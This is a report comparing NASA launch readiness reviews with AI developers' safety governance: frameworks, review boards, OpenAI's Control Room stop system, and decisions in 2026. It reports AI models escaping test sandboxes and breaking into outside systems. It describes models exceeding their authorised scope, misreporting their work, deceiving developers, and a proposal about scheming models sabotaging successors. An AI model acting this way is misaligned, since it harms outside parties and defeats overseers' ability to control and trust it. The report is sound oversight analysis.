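| Independent technical voice | No safety staff at the conference | Safety staff depended on the programme | Engineering and safety polled separately | Three technical authorities polled |
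| Time available | One night | About two weeks | About a month before a Russian flight to the station | Eleven weeks, with the crew on the station |
| New evidence gathered | None | A computer estimate, but no photographs | Impact tests and crack inspections | Thruster tests and a new model |
| Result | Launch as planned | No change to the flight | Later launch with replacement valves | Capsule returned empty |

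The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose NASA will accept a 2% risk of losing a crew, and the best analysis puts the risk somewhere between 1% and 10%. If the programme has to show that the flight is safe, the flight cannot go ahead, because the risk could be above 2%. It can go ahead if the doubters have to show that it is unsafe, because the risk could be as low as 1%. Requiring proof of safety will also hold back some flights that would have gone well.

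The time available affects whether anyone can meet that burden. Thiokol's engineers had one evening, whereas the people at the second STS-119 review could refuse to approve the launch and still have a few weeks to find the missing evidence. A schedule can also create a constant sense of urgency. In the five years before Starliner carried a crew, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date for a total of 41 months.

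An independent technical authority makes it harder to leave objections out, but decision-makers can still overrule them. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both said "no-go" for STS-121 because of the risk from foam. The agency's administrator approved the flight anyway, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight succeeded. Unlike the officials above Marshall in 1986, the administrator knew about the objections when he decided.

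### One agency and four famous decisions

The effect of each difference cannot be measured from these cases, because the reviews differed in several ways at once. The technical advice in the STS-119 review was more independent than in Challenger's, but the review also had more time and a chairman who let the discussion run all day. The cases are also not independent of one another. NASA's leaders cited both shuttle losses when they explained the Starliner decision, and the chairman of the Starliner review had been living on the space station when Columbia broke up.

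All four cases are also well known, so they may not be representative. The shuttle flew 135 missions, and a fair test would include the reviews that approved uneventful flights and those that caused little-known delays. Some of the sources also had reasons to favour a particular account. Kohut and Cohen wrote for a NASA magazine and presented STS-119 as proof that the process worked, while the administrator who released the Starliner report in 2026 was criticising decisions made under his predecessor.

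A launch delay does not by itself show that a readiness review had an effect. In December 2024, NASA postponed Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon, from September 2025 to April 2026. Engineers had spent many months investigating damage to the heat shield on an earlier uncrewed flight, and the capsule's life-support system also needed work. NASA kept the shield but, because of the investigation, changed the planned re-entry path. It made that decision long before the final readiness review.

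## How AI developers organise safety reviews

An AI model can cause harm before its release. During training, it may run programs and try to reach other computers, and the developer's staff may then use it for months before the public can. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were not publicly available escaped from a test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, a former OpenAI researcher compared this to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers. A review held only before release, like NASA's readiness review before a launch, would come too late to prevent such an accident.

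Developers describe their reviews in frontier safety frameworks, documents that set out which capabilities require which safeguards and, in most cases, who decides. Twelve companies have published one since a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares all twelve for SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk.

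### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety staff make the first assessment. In December 2025 the company advertised for a head of preparedness within its Safety Systems organisation, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The job was to work with research, policy and product teams, develop threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to harm), run capability tests, set risk thresholds, and decide when a model needed more safeguards.

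Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, staff compile the test results into a capabilities report and the planned protections into a safeguards report. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several functions, reviews both reports to judge how capable the model is in each risk category and how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place. It then recommends next steps to the company's leadership.

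OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can decide without the advisory group taking part. It could therefore approve a model before the group had formed a view. By contrast, NASA's administrator knew the objections of his chief engineer and his head of safety when he overruled them in 2006.

In 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter and with three other members (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The committee oversees the company's leaders, who brief it on the safety tests for major releases, and it can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says the committee can also halt releases, and cites Kolter's court testimony that the committee had twice formally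 requested a delay.

OpenAI describes the board's power as a veto, not an approval gate, and the board has had it since OpenAI announced the advisory group in December 2023. At that time the framework also contained fixed rules, which MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) quotes. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. Such rules largely leave the decision to whoever sets the risk score.

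OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet legal requirements, has a similar rule without the numbers. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds enough safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff record why, and what conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Recommendations from the advisory group and outside experts inform this record "as available and appropriate".

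OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule out that possibility. In those cases, it put the burden of proof on those who wanted fewer safeguards, as NASA did with Starliner's return. But the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so two careful reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same test results.

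The roles could soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Reviews between stages

Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has described a process that begins well before release. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, the company divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model advances to the next:

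- **Research.** Staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, with no live access to the internet.
- **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for practical work. They can give it access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post.
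- **External deployment.** People and organisations outside the company can use the model.

During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet know how far it can trust the model. Later it relies more on alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as its developers intend, and on controls built into the surrounding system. Before internal deployment, reviewers therefore have to judge whether the evidence of good behaviour is strong enough to justify relaxing some of the containment.

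The post is less definite about who makes that judgement. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. A model must pass a review, but the cross-functional group need not take part. OpenAI may send the group every difficult case and say "may" only so that it can skip trivial ones. But the wording would also allow a research team and its own safety staff to decide an important case without the group.

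The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes one of the new controls, OpenAI's Control Room software, which works without anyone calling a meeting. It gives every research task an identifier. Before a model produces an answer, the system running it must request permission from Control Room, which blocks the request if someone has stopped the task. A stop order takes effect within 35 seconds. Any task in which a model acts as an agent, taking actions by itself, must have an approved safety justification. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request until it recovers. This rule applied first to research on the most advanced models.

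With Control Room, work stops when the approval system fails, whereas Credit Suisse's trading with Archegos continued unless somebody intervened. But software can check only that someone has approved a justification, not whether they read it carefully.

### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

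OpenAI has proposed that several senior leaders review each safety case and that any one of them be able to veto the training run (IT之家, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). The reviewers could include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. The executives in charge of the run would also be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

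Suppose, using Sah and Stiglitz's model, that three leaders each hold a veto and independently pass 80% of good runs and 30% of bad ones. Together they would pass 51% of the good runs and just under 3% of the bad. With the earlier gain of 10 per good run and loss of 100 per bad one, three vetoes would be worth 2.8 per proposed run if 30% of runs were bad, compared with 1.8 for two reviewers who must both agree. If only 1% were bad, three vetoes would be worth 5.0, well below the 8.9 from no review at all. Three vetoes therefore make sense only if dangerous runs are fairly common or the possible loss is much larger than in this example.

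The three leaders would not judge independently either, because they would all read a case that the training team had prepared, and two of them lead research. Holding executives accountable for incidents gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but also could give them a reason to describe an incident as minor.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI presented them as best practices that it expected to revise. In its November post, it then listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

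### Safety staff inside the research organisation

In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety left, and the company placed its safety department under the vice president of research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said this would give safety engineers an earlier say in model development, product design and launch decisions. The company kept the post of head of preparedness at that point.

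The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* later reported that the company had broken up the Preparedness team itself. The article also says the move could be read more favourably, because a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings that nobody acts on. Saxon's earlier, more independent risk function had a similar weakness.

Evidence from banks, however, suggests a risk in having risk staff report to the business they oversee. Wells Fargo's retail risk officer reported to the head of the retail business, whereas Saxon and JP Morgan Private Bank kept separate compliance groups. Whether OpenAI's change weakens its reviews therefore depends partly on whether safety staff can still take an objection to the advisory group or the board without their research managers' consent.

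### Four other developers

Anthropic has relied on two named people where OpenAI has a committee. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer received the capability and safeguards reports and made the final decision. The officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions and making sure the policy had enough resources. The two shared their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, before the company deployed a model.

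The officer had more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, which can only recommend, but was in the same awkward position as a CRO who approves loans. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer. The policy also included a promise that complaints about the officer's own conduct could go to the directors.

Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3 in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues note that the new version removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic publicly explained the change at length. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system built on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Without a fixed commitment to pause, someone who objects to a model has no rule to invoke and has to persuade the people who decide.

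Google DeepMind has become less specific about who reviews its models. Version 2.0 of its framework named three councils, two for safety and responsibility and one for trust and compliance. In version 3.0, the company replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". The councils may still meet, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework which body should review a model.

Microsoft delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives and subjects its framework to ordinary corporate governance, including independent internal audit. Meta's framework mentions a leadership team and leaders from several disciplines. Meta commits to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only where a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's reviewers could apply the rule correctly and still approve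 a dangerous model. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also kept the option of considering competitors' safeguards.

The table covers the main bodies at the five developers. In most of the frameworks, it is unclear who has the final say or a veto.

| Body | Members | Stage covered | Power | Who can overrule it | What the company undertakes to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Staff from several functions | Research to release, but referral is optional | Recommends | The leadership | Test results and reasons for major releases |
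| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Directors | Major releases, with oversight of earlier stages | Can delay a release | Unclear | As above |
| Anthropic, version 2.2: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Two executives | Training and deployment | Decide | Unclear; the board and trust receive reports | Summaries of test results |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0: "appropriate governance function" | Unnamed | Models with critical capabilities | Unclear | Unclear | No commitment to publish test results |
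| Microsoft: designated executives | Senior executives | Development and deployment | Manage risk with delegated authority | Unclear | Capabilities, limitations and risk classification |
| Meta: leadership team | Leaders from several disciplines | Development and release | Decides | Unclear | Model documentation |

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A company scores 0% if it does not mention a practice and 100% if it describes the practice to the highest standard. Vague promises, such as "may consider", score lower than firm ones. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. The governance group covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

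The median governance score was 20%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best practices already found across the frameworks would score 75%. The table shows the criteria most relevant to risk review.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | At least 50% |
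| Management risk committee | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| People who challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 25% | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| All governance criteria | 49% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 12% |

OpenAI also scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, under a separate criterion for advisory committees. Anthropic had an executive risk officer but no standing advisory committee or board risk committee, while OpenAI had the committees but no such officer. US rules require large banks to have both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee.

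Most companies scored much higher for their rules on development and deployment decisions than for having people who could challenge those decisions. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their rules, while seven scored 10% or less for challenge. Only G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, clearly described a management risk committee. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and the general counsel. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

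The scores measure what companies promise in one document, so a developer that ignored its own detailed framework would score better than one with careful reviews and a brief framework. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a company described a process, not whether the process was good. A company could set its danger thresholds far too high without losing marks. Several researchers checked the scores, but the line between a practice that is "partially" addressed (25%) and one that is "moderately" addressed (50%) is still a matter of judgement.

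The criteria also rest on the assumption that structures from older industries work. Credit Suisse would probably have scored well on several of them shortly before its Archegos loss, and the Dodd-Frank studies found no clear benefit from compulsory risk committees. A high governance score is therefore weak evidence that a developer's reviews change its decisions. A low score is somewhat more informative, because staff will find it harder to hold managers to an unwritten procedure.

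### A proposal for internal deployment

Before OpenAI described its three stages, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposed separate bodies to govern internal deployment, defined as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. Stix and colleagues worried mainly that a company might use a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, to help build its successors, and that the model could plant flaws in them that nobody was looking for. They also worried that a company could gain great power from its internal systems without the public knowing.

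Under the proposal, specialists first test a model for dangerous capabilities and scheming. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board then decides which employees, if any, may use it and for what. For example, the board might give security researchers full access and sales staff none. An Internal Deployment Team keeps the board informed about the model's capabilities and any new uses staff have found for it.

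The board would keep working after approval. It could review usage every day, audit permissions after a near miss, and order an outside assessment. Software would record what the model did and lock out users who broke the rules. An AI model's uses can change within a day, so the one or two meetings a year that suit the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's review board would be too few.

Depending on the risks, the oversight board could be an external body or a team in a government agency. Outside members would have less to gain from using the model quickly, but they would depend on employees to tell them what the model was doing. A board that had to approve every use would slow ordinary research.

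Stix and colleagues call their proposal a first prototype and acknowledge that little public information exists about how companies deploy models internally. OpenAI's stage reviews and Control Room now resemble parts of the proposal, but the company still makes the decisions itself.

### What outside rules require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage risk, including during internal deployment. A company that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that commits to a mandatory review in its framework therefore takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by writing that it "may" hold one.

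In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the code and the Californian law. The company assesses the framework at least once a year, presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee, and publishes those changes and the reasons for them within 30 days.

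For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks. This gives a second board formal responsibility, but that board may do little to restrain the rest of the group, as with the British subsidiary that held Credit Suisse's Archegos swaps.

The White House accord of September 2026 comes closest to the Federal Reserve's rule on bank risk committees but, unlike that rule, is voluntary. Six companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

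OpenAI cited the accord in November when it gave the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo, where most of the team behind the internal deployment proposal worked, is sending six people for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would detect a model that tried to do so.

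Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit what it can publish, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

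In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

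## What is known of AI developers' decisions after safety review

AI developers do not publish the minutes of their safety reviews, so outsiders have to reconstruct decisions from company statements, press reports and court papers. These sources usually include the outcome and an official reason, but rarely the names of the people who decided. The table lists the main decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic changed, or may have changed, on safety grounds in the second half of 2026.

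| Decision | Plan before | Reason given | Who explained it | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Release in October | Poor results in alignment tests | The head of safety systems | Test results, but the deciding body is unknown |
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's cyber features | Unclear | A "Critical" rating for cyber capability | The company | A rule in its framework |
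| OpenAI holds back its largest training run (August) | Start the run | Weak containment | The company | An incident |
| OpenAI stops training its top models (September) | Continue training | A model reached the internet | The company | An incident |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | Start in November | Higher standards of security and alignment | The chief executive | The company's own choice, by its account |

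### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was more persistent on difficult tasks than earlier models, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within bounds. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors.

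Test results clearly contributed to the decision, but none of these accounts names the body that made it. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* attributes the delay to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. Those concerns may have gone through the Safety Advisory Group, but the release rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* depend on dangerous capabilities, whereas Jain's reasons concerned the model's behaviour. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, so executives could have held it back without advice from a safety forum.

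Outside pressure may also have influenced the decision. OpenAI announced it the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and days after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. But the timing was also bad for business, because OpenAI's annual developer conference opened the next day and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected sceptics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but he thought many people working on AI sincerely believed in the dangers, and he noted that investors had been reacting badly to safety news.

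OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on the faults, so the decision is closer to a redesign than a cancellation. OpenAI also kept the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, available. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had, for instance by inventing identities to deceive software developers. Either GPT-6.1 did even worse on OpenAI's own tests or the company had raised its standard since the previous release, but Jain's statement did not include the scores needed to tell which.

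### A restricted release

GPT-6 Astra also went through a review. On 1 September OpenAI classified it as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Formal review probably mattered more here than with GPT-6.1, because the framework attaches requirements to the rating. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the lower "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Anyone who wanted to release the full model would have had to dispute the rating or break the rule.

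It is less clear that the review changed a plan. OpenAI said on 7 August, almost four weeks before the release began, that it could not rule out the Critical level. Product staff therefore had time to design a restricted version before any final meeting, which could then have approved it without amendment. That would be an anticipatory change, attributable to the rule even if the meeting itself changed nothing.

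Restricting a product also costs a developer less than refusing to release it, because the developer can still sell the rest of the product and relax the limits for selected customers. By November OpenAI had given some customers in its security programme access to a separate GPT-6 Cyber model, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

### Pauses that followed incidents

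OpenAI's training pauses have a more obvious cause. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions after unreleased models reached outside systems during cyber tests in July. OpenAI started the run on 28 August, according to its later account, *Path to Astra*.

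On 20 September a research model in training exploited a fault in the settings for DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

In both cases the models' behaviour prompted the pause, and a forum could at most have influenced how long the pause lasted and what had to change. The second incident came 23 days after OpenAI had judged its new controls good enough to start the big run, though it may not have happened in that run. The people who made that judgement had missed at least one weakness, which suggests that their approval was weak evidence of containment. They were not necessarily careless, since even a thorough review will overlook some configuration errors.

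OpenAI similarly concluded that sandboxing alone could not contain highly capable models, and now monitors them across most uses, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic presents its delay as a choice that no incident forced. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which chief executive Dario Amodei writes that the company decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it then had. It therefore moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic will wait longer if the improvements are inadequate by then.

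Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, alongside the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others. It also began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Small-scale research continued during the delay.

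Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up nearly half of the lead. Nine months before this delay, Anthropic had removed its commitments to pause unilaterally, so a company can evidently delay without a rule that requires it to.

But Amodei writes only that "we" decided. The public learned of the November plan from the same essay that announced the change, whereas NASA's programme had recorded its recommendation to fly STS-119 before the review. Outsiders cannot tell from the essay whether a safety officer objected, whether the chief executive acted first, or whether the schedule would have slipped anyway.

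Anthropic was under a lot of pressure at the time. It had listed its shares on 19 November, and METR had recently estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Business Standard, citing Axios, reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had also been asking whether their most advanced internal models could be released safely, and that some questioned whether training should continue before safety methods improved. These pressures could have contributed to the delay even if it was proactive in Amodei's sense, meaning that no incident prompted it.

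Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During this period, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In Aghion and Tirole's model, urgency moves real authority away from the person who is supposed to check a proposal. A compulsory wait gives reviewers back some of the time they lose when a decision is urgent.

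The 14-day wait does not apply to security and safety research once Anthropic has established that a model is safe to use internally. Researchers could disagree about which work qualifies, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The wait is also short compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

Anthropic has also paused some releases, but the extent is unclear. Scripps News reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models but continued to update its two most powerful lines, Mythos and Fable, in recent months.

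### Reviews that companies skipped, shortened or resisted

Developers behaved less well in older cases, most of which became public through former employees or leaked documents. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in late 2022 without waiting for approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had.

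The joint board's approval was formally required, but Microsoft had the model and could use it without the board's consent. OpenAI has since created its own review bodies, and its Control Room software blocks research tasks that lack an approved safety justification. The software makes it harder for OpenAI's staff to skip a step, but it would probably not stop a partner that ran the model on its own computers.

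OpenAI did review GPT-4o before releasing it in May 2024, but quickly. The Washington Post reported that staff had about a week for the main safety tests and that the company sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI denied cutting corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It rated the model's risk as "medium", a level at which its rules allowed release, so a longer review might have led to the same decision. But because the invitations went out before the results were known, staff could reasonably doubt that a bad result would have delayed the launch.

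OpenAI has since introduced safety cases for training and reviews between stages, and IT之家 reports that the company acknowledges these measures slow releases. GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a change than either procedure, because OpenAI abandoned its launch date at an awkward moment.

In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would introduce an "adult mode" in December, allowing verified adults to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that members of OpenAI's council on wellbeing, an outside advisory group, had opposed the plan, partly because they feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that children would get access. OpenAI postponed the feature more than once, and the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

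OpenAI's decision matched the council's advice, but most FDA decisions also match the advice the agency receives, and a match alone cannot show that the advice was persuasive. OpenAI also had trouble reliably telling adults from minors, and staff and investors had misgivings. The council may have changed the decision, or it may have reached early a conclusion that OpenAI would have reached anyway.

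NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and other risks in new product features. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones.

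If Meta kept the same number of reviewers for the remaining tenth of cases, each reviewer could spend ten times as long on a case, which might well improve the decisions that matter most. But the software relies on answers from the product team, including those that determine whether a case counts as low-risk. At BancaMia, a computer score made loan committees work harder, but a committee still discussed every application.

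### Counts of reviews, not of changes

Microsoft and Google have published figures on their internal reviews. Microsoft's staff must report planned uses of AI that could, for example, cause injury or affect someone's legal rights, and a central team then advises on them. In its 2024 transparency report, the company counted more than 900 of these "sensitive use" submissions since 2019, including about 300 in 2023. It did not give the share that led to refusal or redesign.

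One case has a documented result. Microsoft's software for imitating a person's voice went through a sensitive-use review. The company then limited the service to approved customers and purposes, and added technical checks to confirm that the speaker was taking part. The need for such limits is obvious for a tool that can impersonate people, so the product team might have proposed some of them without the review.

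Google disclosed slightly more in December 2018, six months after it adopted its AI principles, when it reported completing more than 100 reviews. Most proposals complied with the principles, Google modified some, and in a small number of cases it held back a product, including a general-purpose facial recognition service. As with the Israeli boards, refusals were few and modifications more common, but Google gave no numbers for either.

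The number of cases submitted for review mainly shows that staff are referring proposals. Microsoft's submissions could double because employees became more careful, the company built more AI products, or the rules became broader. To count the changes made after review, outsiders would also need the teams' original plans.

### What the embedded assessors will examine

The four organisations that OpenAI let in in November could gather evidence of this kind, but most of their first assignments are to study models rather than decisions. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It can choose its priorities within that run. According to thezvi, METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment and had also asked to analyse internal incidents. Goodfire will study what happens inside models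 during training, and ITPro notes that this work will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's work with OpenAI comes closest to examining whether safety reviews change decisions. Transluce will first spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two organisations plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which OpenAI would also share information on how test results influence release decisions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so some of the most relevant cases could remain secret.

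thezvi objects that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main function. Access to staff is another problem. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR. An employee who wanted to report that managers had ignored a review would probably not come forward on those terms.

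Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the arrangements as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary. OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the three over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration, so they have a grievance, but they also know the company's practices first-hand.

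Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, defended the assessors' access as deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Some limits are reasonable, since the assessors will see trade secrets and security weaknesses. But to establish whether a review changed a release, an assessor would need the release plan and the reviewers' recommendation, both dated before the leadership decided, and none of the first assignments clearly includes them.

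### California's allegations

A court could obtain documents that an invited assessor cannot. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI for public nuisance and for unfair and fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and continued tests despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the July attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from the test environment. No court has tested these claims.

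If staff "missed" the signs, no review body could have acted on them, and the remedy would be better monitoring. If the signs were "ignored", meaning that staff saw them and managers carried on, OpenAI failed to use information it had, much as Credit Suisse did with Archegos. The complaint's opening paragraphs do not name a forum that approved the tests or a person who overruled such a forum.

The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections when it experiments with models. This alone is weak evidence of neglect, because testers often have to switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. The state's stronger allegation is that OpenAI did this in an environment it had reason to think was insecure. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but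 refused to give details of all the incidents. Without full details, the number means little, because the incidents could range from trivial to serious.

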